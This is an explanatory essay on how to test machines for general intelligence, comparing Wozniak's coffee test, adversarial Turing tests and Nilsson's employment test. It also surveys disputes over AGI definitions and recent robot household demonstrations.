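# Testing machines for general intelligence: household tasks, adversarial conversation, or both

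## What must a test of general machine intelligence show?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and do a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level. A machine that has it is called an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI systems, by contrast, work in only one domain or a handful. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is narrow because its skill at Go would not help it read a contract.

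People disagree over whether AGI already exists. At the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might later look back on the model as the point when AGI arrived. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, answered in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* that he was confident people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot.

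Academics had already disagreed in the same way. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that their opponents had mistaken good test results for flexible competence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, still treats AGI as a future development. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that he had raised his probability of its arrival by 2028 from 50% to 65%. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system AGI would have to copy.

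If all these people had agreed on a test beforehand, they could settle their argument by running it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. No proposed test is widely accepted, and Walsh doubts that any single test ever will be, because AGI is supposed to be general.

### What people mean by AGI

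Part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, compared AGI in 2026 to a cloud, which looks like one object from a distance but like many separate points from inside. She attributes this to jaggedness, meaning that current systems are far above human level at some things and below it at others. If machines had advanced evenly from the intelligence of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, they would have met most definitions of AGI at about the same time, and nobody would have had to choose between the definitions.

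Whether current machines qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends largely on the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, judged that current systems clearly don't meet this definition, because meeting it would require employers to prefer the machine for almost any job. Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI, used a less demanding definition in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, where AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. In November 2026, he called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI by that standard.

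Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, whose users could ask for an open-ended set of things. Musser explains that a system's generality and its intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while those early language models were general but barely articulate.

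Other definitions are based on learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that reached its present level by reading most of the Internet might do very well by Mollick's definition and badly by this one.

Whether AGI needs a body is also an open question, which matters for any test that takes place in a kitchen. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, early definitions included physical work such as making coffee or fixing a car, but most of the field dropped the physical part as robotics fell behind computing. Chen and colleagues defend leaving it out. Erika Johnson's account for the University of California says their essay cites the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost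 entirely through text and synthesised speech and whose intelligence nobody doubted.

Agreeing on a definition of general machine intelligence would not end disagreement about whether a system meets it. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews gave 103 AI researchers a single definition: a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build one. The sample is small, and some of the spread is ordinary disagreement about the future. But the respondents also disagreed about whether any product already on the market met the definition, though they all had the same definition and the same products to consider.

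### Inferring an ability from a performance

General intelligence is a fact about what a machine would do across an open-ended range of tasks, most of which nobody will ever give it. An observer sees only a finite record of successes and failures and must infer the rest. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) derives a similar limit from a set of axioms, concluding that the successes of large language models are evidence of competence on the particular mix of tasks that produced them, but not of generality across every possible mix.

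Researchers cannot yet avoid the problem by examining a machine's internal workings. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors and so not a sceptic, acknowledges in Johnson's account that researchers lack a detailed explanation of how language models' abilities emerged.

The same performance can also come from very different causes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recall an experiment from 1964 in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then sorted pictures they had never seen. Few would credit the pigeons with much abstract thought. With human candidates, examiners can lean on what they know about humans. Someone who does well on an IQ test is presumably not a bundle of special-purpose routines for number sequences and verbal analogies. A computer might be exactly that, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, warn that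 such a machine could earn a respectable IQ score and be next to useless at anything else. (The first of these authors is the same Shane Legg.)

How much the cause of a machine's behaviour matters depends on what one wants to know. Someone who cares only about what the machine can do will treat its inner workings as evidence of how it would perform on untested tasks. No test of behaviour will be enough for someone who thinks that intelligence consists in the right kind of inner process. Legg and Hutter observe that this objection applies to nearly every intelligence test.

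### Verdicts and scores

A pass/fail test consists of one or more trials that produce a verdict. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare systems. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, sorted a set of proposed AGI tests into these two classes and found the verdicts uninformative. A score shows small gains, but a failing verdict doesn't show how close a machine came to passing and gives its developer almost no information about what to fix.

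ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which Astra became known, shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the goal and the rules. Humans can solve all of them. A model plays through a harness, the software that gives it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that lets any company's model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserves Astra's own reasoning from one request to the next. Even before anyone infers an ability from these scores, the performance they measure is that of a model together with its software.

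Neither number can settle the disagreement between Brockman and Walsh without a threshold score for general intelligence, and ARC Prize declines to set one. In its report, it writes of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Pass/fail tests may keep their appeal despite McPherson's complaints because the public dispute is over a yes-or-no question. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, also defends them on technical grounds. In *how to test for artificial general intelligence*, he argues that a judge who is free to set any task measures generality better than a test set fixed in advance.

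### The kitchen and the hostile conversation

One well-known pass/fail proposal is the coffee test, also called the Wozniak test after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee. The task is embodied, meaning that the machine must perceive and act on the physical world through a body. The test is attractive because nearly any adult can pass it and no two kitchens are alike. McPherson, who lists coffee-making among the practical tests, grants that success would indicate intelligence, though not necessarily general intelligence.

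The other proposal is based on Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a hidden human and a hidden machine, or with only one of them, and must tell human from machine. The adversarial Turing test is a stricter form in which the judges try their best to expose the machine and the human participants try to prove they are human. Judges may raise any subject, so the machine cannot prepare for only a few.

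Each proposal leaves out most of what the other covers, so some people would demand both. A combined test has several different kinds of parts, and the examiners combine the results into one verdict or score. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage propose a version with ten very different tasks. A system must complete at least eight before they would call the result strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

### How a test can mislead

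A test of general intelligence can pass a system that lacks it (a false pass) or fail a system that has it (a false fail). Legg and Hutter report that both happened in early conversational tests. Judges mistook some plainly unintelligent programs for people, and at least one judge mistook a person for a program, reasoning that no human could know that much about Shakespeare.

Gaming, one of two common sources of false passes, means raising the result on a test without raising the ability the test should show. For example, if a driving examiner always uses the same route and everybody knows it, an instructor can drill a pupil on the junctions along it. The pupil can then pass without being able to drive competently on other roads.

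A test can also be too narrow, leaving out much of the ability it should show. If a driving test took place entirely in a car park, a candidate could pass honestly by reversing and parking, and we would still learn little about how they would manage on a motorway. Keeping the route secret, which would fix the known-route examination, would not fix this problem.

Real benchmarks raise both worries, narrowness and gaming. ARC Prize describes its own games as tightly bounded, with fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and so unlike the open-ended world outside. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that developers increasingly train their systems on benchmark questions or close imitations of them. Their complaint reflects Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. For example, a driving school's pass rate is probably a fair guide to its teaching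 until schools start competing on pass rates.

A false fail occurs when a candidate has the ability being tested but fails for another reason, as when a good driver stalls from nerves. A language model without arms cannot lift a mug, but whether its failure in a kitchen test is a false fail depends on whether general intelligence requires a body, which is disputed.

### Criteria for judging a test

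Legg and Hutter listed properties that a test of machine intelligence should have, and McPherson later applied the same criteria to pass/fail tests and benchmarks. Five of these criteria are most relevant to tests based on household tasks and adversarial conversation.

| Criterion | What Legg and Hutter require | McPherson on pass/fail tests | McPherson on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The test captures intelligence and not some related quantity | Success at one task cannot show that an agent adapts to unforeseen environments | Scores can correlate with later performance, and hidden tasks test unseen skills |
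| Range | The test covers low levels of intelligence up to superintelligence | Without a scale, the question of range does not arise | From success at one task to success at all of them |
| Bias | The test favours no culture or species | Its tasks are ones that people associate with intelligence | Designers can avoid knowledge peculiar to one kind of agent, and state what they assume |
| Completeness of definition | No part of the test remains unspecified | None of the proposals spells out its setting and rules in full | Designers can write the whole test in explicit mathematics |
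| Universality | The test is not centred on humans | The tasks come from human interests | The tasks need not interest humans |

Their other criteria include objectivity, meaning the result should not depend on a judge's opinion, and practicality, meaning examiners can run the test quickly and automatically. McPherson gives pass/fail tests lower marks on both.

McPherson concludes that benchmarks are better than pass/fail tests on every count. The comparison is a little unfair, because he judges the pass/fail tests as they stand but credits benchmarks with what a careful designer could achieve. Actual benchmarks fall short of that standard. François Chollet, who created the ARC series, argued that the approach to AGI should centre on humans, and he built the first ARC benchmark on knowledge that people have from birth or acquire very early, so it is not universal and was never supposed to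 be. Benchmarks are also limited in range. McPherson himself says that a benchmark is no use for an agent that can do every task in it, and with its second harness Astra has come very close to that point on ARC-AGI-3.

Bias towards humans is less of a fault in a test for AGI than in a test for intelligence of any kind, because "about human level" is part of what AGI means. It is still a fault when a test rewards human habits unrelated to ability. Legg and Hutter give the example of a machine that must fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic to pass for a person.

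They also describe a measure that avoids human tasks altogether, which they call universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the class of all computable environments, like every game that a computer program could define. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that environment. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The measure is exact, covers everything from simple adaptive agents to superintelligence, and needs no human judge. However, nobody can run it as it stands, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. By contrast, anyone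 can picture the coffee test and the hostile conversation, but their short descriptions leave most of the rules unwritten.

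## What does making coffee in a stranger's kitchen measure?

The coffee test comes from a prediction by Steve Wozniak. In an interview published by PC World in July 2007, he said he thought no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Assembly Magazine reports that he has since dared entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup.

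Someone else turned the remark into a test after the AGI Roadmap Workshop, which Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised at the University of Tennessee one weekend in October 2009 to find milestones on the way to AGI. The researchers there looked for tasks that a general intelligence could do and a hand-coded narrow program could not. Within days, one of them published his own proposal, "The Wozniak Test", in *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a post on the blog of the Foresight Institute, a Californian institute concerned mainly with nanotechnology.

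The post has no byline, but J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, almost certainly wrote it. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as the institute's president in 2009 and 2010. In a related post, Foresight Institute's *AI*, the writer mentions terminology he introduced in *Beyond AI*, which is Hall's book. Hall and eleven others also wrote *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), where the protocol reappears almost word for word.

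In 2009, Hall called the test a *pons asinorum* for embodied AGI. The phrase, Latin for "bridge of asses", is the traditional nickname for an early proposition in Euclid that weak students could not get past, so it suggests a first serious hurdle. By 2012, the test had become "a Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI", which sounds more like a final test. However, Adams and colleagues also put it on a chart as one of several milestones and reserved the far corner, which represented full human-level intelligence, for a much broader test.

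Hall wanted an alternative to the Turing test partly because he thought it measured the wrong thing, since a machine has to fool a judge as well as be intelligent. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) reports another common complaint, that the test focuses too much on language and isn't grounded in the physical world. A robot making coffee doesn't have to fool anyone, and it can't complete the task by talking.

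### The protocol, step by step

The robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment. It has to ring a bell, use a knocker or knock, then explain itself to whoever answers and wait to be invited in. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's developers and no special knowledge of AI, so the robot can't rely on hearing the phrases its engineers rehearsed. This step requires speech recognition, language and some manners. Adams and colleagues add that the robot should recognise when it has knocked on the wrong door, when nobody is home and when the householder doesn't want it inside, and respond appropriately in each case.

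Next, the robot has to find the kitchen, which tests vision and navigation. It must not bump into people, walls, furniture or pets on the way. If the householder points or walks ahead, the robot has to understand whether to go where they pointed or follow them.

In the kitchen, the robot must find the coffee and the equipment. It may ask questions, and in practice it has to, because it must make the coffee to the householder's taste, which it can't learn by searching the cupboards. Hall gives "the coffee's in that cabinet over there" as an example of a likely answer. To use that answer, the robot has to connect the words with a gesture, and the gesture with one cabinet among several.

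Making the coffee requires manipulation and some grasp of everyday physics. Hall thought a robot pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup might have to model what was happening and correct itself as it went. The equipment may also be incomplete. Adams and colleagues point out that a drip pot still works without its top but a percolator does not. A robot could work this out by simulating the physics or have learned it from earlier experience with pots.

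Nobody may physically help the robot, so the householder can say where the filter papers are but can't hand them over. The protocol doesn't limit the number of questions the robot may ask, so a patient householder could talk it through the whole job and do most of its planning. The robot must then serve the coffee in another room, which requires it to carry a full cup through the house and remember where the householder is.

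Hall thought the hardest part was coordinating all of this. In ordinary robotics research, engineers define the problem and arrange the setting, but in the coffee test "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them". According to Science News, researchers have mostly tested AI models on discrete problems with known answers, while people often have to work out what the problem is, whether they can solve it and when to give up.

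Hall used a ten-year-old as his human benchmark, guessing that after a week of watching and practising in a variety of homes, the child could make coffee in the vast majority of homes. The protocol doesn't turn this into a pass mark, and it specifies no number of houses, time limit or penalty for breakages. The number of houses matters a lot, because a robot that can cope with half of all kitchens has a 50% chance of passing in one randomly chosen house but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing in all of ten randomly chosen houses.

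### Is general learning the only affordable route?

Hall grants that a team could hand-code most of the skills his test requires, but argues that programming the movements for every case would be prohibitively expensive, because kitchens differ in their layout, their coffee makers, the containers that hold the coffee and much else. To illustrate, if kitchens differed in five ways, with 20 common variants of each, there would be 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million, combinations. Hall notes that if a team only wanted coffee, it would be much cheaper to build a coffee maker into the robot. He concludes that the only economical way to pass is to build a robot with general learning skills, which could then learn any similar domestic chore.

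This is a good argument against scripting every movement, but it covers only two methods, hand-coding and general learning. Engineers could also train a single large neural network on recordings of coffee-making from many homes. If the network learned to handle each of the 100 individual variants and to combine what it had learned, a few thousand kitchens might be enough, rather than all 3.2 million combinations. The robot would have learned its skill, as Hall predicted, but might still be unable to fold a towel. AlphaGo also learned its game through training, and it is still narrow.

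Hall's argument has some merit. A robot that can open unfamiliar cupboards, grip handles, pour liquids and follow a stranger's directions has already learned much of what it needs for cooking and washing up, and it would be far less narrow than AlphaGo. But the cost argument can't settle whether its skills extend to other chores. That needs an experiment. An examiner could wait until the robot had served the coffee and then, without having warned the developers, ask it to make toast or put the shopping away. The protocol includes no such request. If it did, a pass would be much better evidence of the general learning that Hall wanted to detect.

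Another way to repair the argument is to limit practice. A child who visits four homes a day for a week sees 28 homes. A robot whose developers had to record coffee-making in 10,000 homes would have needed about 360 times as many. Under ARC Prize's definition, which counts efficiency of learning, this robot would rate poorly even if its coffee were excellent. The comparison is a bit unfair to the robot, because the child also has ten years of experience handling cups, taps and cupboard doors. A reasonable rule would limit the robot's practice at making coffee but not its earlier, more general experience.

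The argument also depends on prices, which change. According to a related Foresight Institute post, existing techniques were already enough to build the equivalent of "a dull but functional human" out of programmed skills and some ability to learn new ones. The post said that probably no existing robot could come close to passing the coffee test, but attributed this to the lack of a huge, coordinated project, which would have cost more than one more dull human was worth. It predicted that cheaper hardware and better software would change this, quite possibly by 2020. Passing could also become more valuable. If the public came to accept the coffee test as proof of AGI, a company would have a strong reason to spend a fortune on kitchen skills alone.

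### Loopholes

Adams and colleagues used the same cost argument to claim that the test would be "extremely difficult to cheat". The written rules deal with some ways of cheating better than others.

| Loophole | What the protocol does about it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A coffee maker built into the robot | The robot must locate equipment in the house. The 2012 version specifies "local" supplies and equipment. | Very little, if examiners enforce the 2012 wording |
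| A database of every coffee maker on sale | It permits the database, on the grounds that knowing the machine does not supply the movements for a particular kitchen | How much the robot worked out for itself |
| A rehearsed house | The householder has no connection with the developers, and the test is meant for an unfamiliar house | Who picks the house, and whether the developers may scan it or practise in an identical flat next door |
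| A hidden human operator | It forbids physical assistance | Whether steering the robot by remote control counts as physical assistance |

An examiner could easily prevent developers from rehearsing in the test house by choosing an address at random after they had handed over the finished robot. A hidden human operator is harder to rule out. Someone in a van with a headset and controllers could do the entire job, and the householder would see a robot making coffee. Cutting the robot's wireless connection would prevent this, but it would also disable a robot that legitimately ran its software in a data centre. The examiner would instead have to inspect what was at the other end of the connection.

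In another of the workshop's scenarios, a virtual pupil attends a real high-school class. Adams and colleagues allow hidden staff to do the pupil's speech recognition and scene analysis if necessary, without the other students knowing. This was legitimate because it let research on higher abilities go ahead before machine perception was good enough. In a coffee test, the same arrangement would hide whether the machine had the abilities that the examiner wanted to see.

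### The employment test

The broader test at the far corner of the workshop's chart is the "employment test", which Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. Machines must do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs they can perform acceptably. His sample of 22 occupations from an American jobs database includes dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. A second post from the Foresight Institute quotes the proposal at length.

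Adams and colleagues call the coffee test a special case of Nilsson's test, and the Foresight post notes that the job of "maid and housekeeping cleaner" already includes everything the coffee test requires. A robot that can't make coffee in an unfamiliar house therefore can't do everything a housekeeper might have to do, but making the coffee demonstrates only a small part of one job out of 22.

Because Nilsson's test produces a fraction, it avoids McPherson's complaint that a failing verdict doesn't show how close a machine came. But no single person could do all of the jobs on Nilsson's list, and a machine that could would in one sense be well beyond human level. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and answered that "humans do all of those things", which is true of humans collectively. "About human level" might refer to one person or to a whole workforce.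 Nilsson's test compares the machine with a workforce, while the coffee test requires something that nearly any adult can do.

A long list of tasks also invites what Adams and colleagues call the "big switch statement", a collection of narrow programs with code that selects the right one for each task. Nilsson wanted to avoid this, and argued for general-purpose, educable systems that start with minimal built-in abilities and can learn any of thousands of jobs. But the fraction of jobs a system can do doesn't show whether it learned them or its developers built 22 separate programs, so his test shares this weakness with the coffee test. *Beyond the Turing Test* has a more recent version of Nilsson's idea, asking whether an AI can ["hold down a job"]. That phrasing may help a little, since anyone who keeps a job for long has to deal with things outside the job description.

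### Why test something so easy?

Machines already do well at difficult examinations, and the usual justification for testing their general intelligence with a chore that a child can do is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec (1988) observed in *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky similarly thought that the hardest human skills to reverse engineer are the ones we use without being aware of them.

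Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns that human exams are designed to distinguish between people or to judge whether someone is fit for something, so they don't need to test what every candidate can do. A law exam doesn't check whether candidates can find the right room and open the door, because almost every candidate can. We can't assume a machine has these abilities, and the coffee test checks a few of them directly.

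According to Wikipedia, the AI researcher Allen Newell described a version of Moravec's paradox in 1983 as a myth that had grown up in the field. The paradox is a generalisation about the machines of a particular period, and better robots could make it obsolete.

Even where the paradox holds, it shows only that a task is difficult for machines, not that the difficulty has much to do with intelligence. One robot might drop a mug because its fingers are too weak, and another might pour coffee onto the base of an upturned mug because it didn't infer that the mug had to be turned over. The second failure counts much more against a claim of general intelligence, but a pass/fail verdict doesn't distinguish them. An examiner could preserve the difference by recording how each attempt failed.

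### Minds without bodies

A person paralysed from the neck down would fail the coffee test as written, because the rules forbid physical help. Nobody would conclude that the person lacked general intelligence. This is the clearest example of a false fail and the basis of the case against requiring a body.

Chen and colleagues use Stephen Hawking and two imaginary examples to argue that intelligence does not depend on physical ability. In a passage that appears in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that people would recognise intelligence in an alien who communicated only by radio, or in a brain kept alive in a vat. They consider the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. According to Johnson, they also argue that nobody considers humans less intelligent for lacking an octopus's ability to control eight arms independently.

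Some readers of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, were unconvinced. Will Conner replied that the important thing is receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it, rather than having a body as such. He added that the alien and the brain in a vat might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent, and that Hawking was an embodied human being with aims of his own. Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daniel Story argued that if controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, they can't dismiss it as anthropocentric, because their own definition is based on humans.

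Story's objection depends on whether motor control counts as cognitive, and people may disagree about that even if they agree about everything else. Conner's requirement seems easier to defend, but a test can meet it without using a kitchen. A program that plays an unfamiliar computer game also gets feedback from its environment and has to adapt, so someone could accept his point and still think a test on a screen was enough.

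Others emphasise how people become intelligent. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) points out that we learn about the world by interacting with it, for example by pushing an object to see if it falls. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) describes human intelligence as social, embodied and collective. These points weaken the Hawking example, since he grew up with working hands and lost the use of them as an adult. His life shows that a person can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not that someone could acquire it without a body. Still, these points don't show that a machine must learn the way a child does.

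Neither Hall nor Adams and colleagues insisted on a body. Hall offered the coffee protocol as a test for *embodied* AGI. Adams and colleagues also included a scenario in which a system works through a school reading curriculum without a body, and they suggested that researchers could sometimes have a person stand in for machine vision and fine motor control until the technology improved.

Adapting that suggestion could make the coffee test fairer. The candidate would see the house through a camera and direct a surrogate, who would carry out only simple physical instructions. A paralysed person could pass this version, and a language model that accepts images could at least attempt it. The candidate would still have to deal with the householder, search an unfamiliar kitchen and notice when something had gone wrong. The surrogate would have to be strictly literal, because one who acted on "make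 the coffee" would do the whole test for the candidate.

The surrogate version leaves out the pouring, gripping and carrying. At least nine of the 22 jobs on Nilsson's list, including dishwasher and roofer's helper, plainly require a body, so a machine without one could do at most 13 of them, or 59%. People who think "general" includes acting in an unplanned physical setting can reasonably say that the surrogate version leaves out too much. But everyone knows in advance that a machine without a body will fail the original test, so nobody would learn anything new from the result. The surrogate version could at least show whether such a machine would know what to do in the kitchen.

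## How far have robots got with household tasks?

As of late 2026, there seems to be no credible claim that a robot has passed the whole coffee test. Robots have made coffee in demonstrations, and other robots have done simple chores in unfamiliar homes. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) gives 2034 as the experts' median forecast for a strict version, in which a robot makes coffee without mistakes in three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home. Gunz works for an investment firm and doesn't identify the experts, so the date deserves little weight.

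### The Edinburgh coffee robot

The best-documented coffee-making robot is an arm with seven joints, built by a team at the University of Edinburgh. *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks* (Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user told the robot that they were tired and had friends coming for cake, then asked for a hot drink and a plate decorated with an animal. The robot chose coffee, made it and drew on the plate.

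GPT-4, an older language model from OpenAI, received the spoken request and a camera image, and divided the job into steps. For each step, it looked up code for similar movements, such as scooping, pouring or opening a door, in a library of examples that the researchers had prepared, and adapted that code. The camera system located the objects about once every three seconds. A force sensor near the gripper measured how much water the arm had poured, even when the camera couldn't see the cup. If someone moved the mug, the arm could follow it.

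Mon-Williams and colleagues write that the robot completed the task in "one shot", but their main text gives no success rate over repeated attempts. They did measure parts of the system. The camera software always recognised their white cup under the experimental conditions, but its success rate fell to about 90% when 20–30% of the cup was hidden, and to about 20% when 80–90% was hidden. When pouring slowly, the arm was off by about 5 grams in every 100.

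According to a statement from the University of Edinburgh (2025), the robot arm worked out how to open drawers with mechanisms it had never encountered as it looked for a mug. This comes closest to what the coffee test demands. However, the researchers had told the system in advance how to handle the kettle, spoon and door handle.

The arm didn't attempt most of the coffee test. It had no wheels or legs, so it never knocked on a stranger's door, found its way to the kitchen or carried a full cup to another room. Software confined its gripper to a space of roughly 1.1 by 0.6 by 1 metres. The arm announced its plan without asking how anybody took their coffee, and it mixed instant coffee, so it didn't have to work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee maker.

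Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, has made a more difficult drink, an espresso. Jacobs's *The age of household robots might finally be here* describes the demonstration, which took place in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. Memo filled the filter holder with ground coffee, pressed the coffee down, locked the holder into the machine, placed a cup, started the brew and served the drink. The Edinburgh arm neither operated a coffee machine nor served the drink. However, a developer's demonstration of one success doesn't show how many attempts failed before it.

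### Homes the robots had never seen

A robot that works in one kitchen may not work in another. When the robotics company Figure showed its Helix 02 system handling a dishwasher for four minutes without human intervention, Futurism's *Take My Money* cautioned that nobody knew how the robot would do in a different and perhaps messier kitchen. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that developers rarely show robots doing tasks in unfamiliar settings, with folding laundry and tidying bedrooms as exceptions.

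Much of the evidence for those exceptions comes from the company Physical Intelligence. *π0.5* (2025) describes a neural network of the same name that turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. The company's researchers tested it on wheeled, two-armed robots in three real homes that were not used in its training. A person gave a single command, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and the network chose the steps for the next two to five minutes.

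The researchers also varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved with more places, and the network trained on 104 did about as well as one trained in the test homes. Hall expected the variety of kitchens to make hand-coding far too expensive. For dishes, laundry and beds, training in about a hundred places seems to have covered much of that variety. But the network also learned from other robots and from captioned images and questions on the web, and versions without this extra training did significantly worse.

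Web data helped most with unfamiliar objects. Physical Intelligence reports that when a command named a type of object absent from the robot training data, the full network went for the right object 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a version trained without web data. This is a modest sign of generality, since knowledge from pictures and text carried over to a physical task.

In 2026, Figure ran a larger test, taking a humanoid running Helix 2.5 into 30 unfamiliar homes around San Francisco to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. The robot completed 56% of whole tasks, compared with 9% for a comparable network without prior training on recordings of human behaviour. These are the company's own figures and have not been independently peer reviewed.

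| System | Task and setting | Amount of testing | Result | Human help | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh arm | Coffee and plate decoration in a constrained kitchen scene | A demonstration | Completed | A spoken request and a prepared library of movements | Mon-Williams and colleagues |
| π0.5 | Dishes, drawers and laundry baskets in three unfamiliar homes | 10 trials per task and home | Consistent success, scored by share of steps done | One command per task | *π0.5* |
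| DYNA-1 | Folding napkins | More than 850 napkins in 24 hours | 99.4% | No interventions | Rivière and Denain |
| Helix 2.5 | Tidying, towels and beds in unfamiliar homes | 30 homes | 56% of whole tasks | No direct intervention, by Figure's account | Gulf News |

The scores for π0.5 and Helix 2.5 aren't comparable. A robot that put half the dishes in the sink on every attempt would score about 50% by Physical Intelligence's method and zero by a method that counted only completed tasks. The coffee test also gives no partial credit. A robot with a 56% chance of success in each home would succeed in three out of three randomly chosen homes only 18% of the time.

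The napkin folder is by far the most reliable system in the table, and also the narrowest. Reliability drops when tasks become more varied. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence tested π0.6, a successor to π0.5, on household challenges that included doors, keys and a greasy pan (Harvey, 2025, *The Robot Olympics Are Here*). Rivière and Denain put the average reliability on these challenges at around 52%, although the company had collected up to nine hours of training data specifically for most of them. The robot turned a key in one lock but had not shown that it could open others.

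Cooking was further behind. Rivière and Denain found robots that could make a peanut butter sandwich or an omelette, but none that had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations by building on skills it already had. Hall hoped the coffee test would detect that ability.

### Was a person at the controls?

A video of a robot doing housework doesn't show whether a person is controlling it, and some home robots depend on people. Rivière and Denain judged that Neo, a $20,000 humanoid from the company 1X, did not appear autonomous when it watered plants. Loki Robotics ran wheeled cleaning robots on campuses and in corporate buildings for more than six months, in eight-hour shifts, but noted that many unusual situations required remote operation.

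Other claims of autonomy rest on the developer's word. Elon Musk publicly asked whether someone was remotely operating Figure's robot in a video of it tidying a living room. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, replied that the system was fully autonomous. Particle.news' *Figure AI Posts Helix 02 Humanoid Demo Claiming Fully Autonomous Home Chores* describes the company's explanation of the robot's behaviour as not yet independently verified.

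Remote operation is also a common way to train robots. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) features Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee through a robot. Such training is legitimate if he doesn't operate the robot during the test, although the robot gets far more practice at one movement than Hall's ten-year-old would get in a week.

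If a person can make coffee by remotely operating a robot, using only its cameras and grippers, then the robot's body is good enough for the job. When the same robot fails on its own, the likely cause is its software.

### A language model directing a robot

Unlike most of the systems above, HomeBody, from Stanford University and the California Institute of Technology, does not use a network trained on movements to turn an instruction into motion. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, GPT-6 Astra directs a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall using five ready-made skills, such as gripping an object or opening a drawer. Astra determines what should happen and where, and a laptop calculates how the arm should move.

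HomeBody starts by exploring the kitchen. Astra chooses where the robot should look, cameras and a laser scanner measure the room, and the system builds a digital copy of it, which acts as a memory for things out of sight. According to the Florida broadcaster WFTV, remembering where things are in an unfamiliar home and finishing a task after something has changed are harder than performing in a prepared room.

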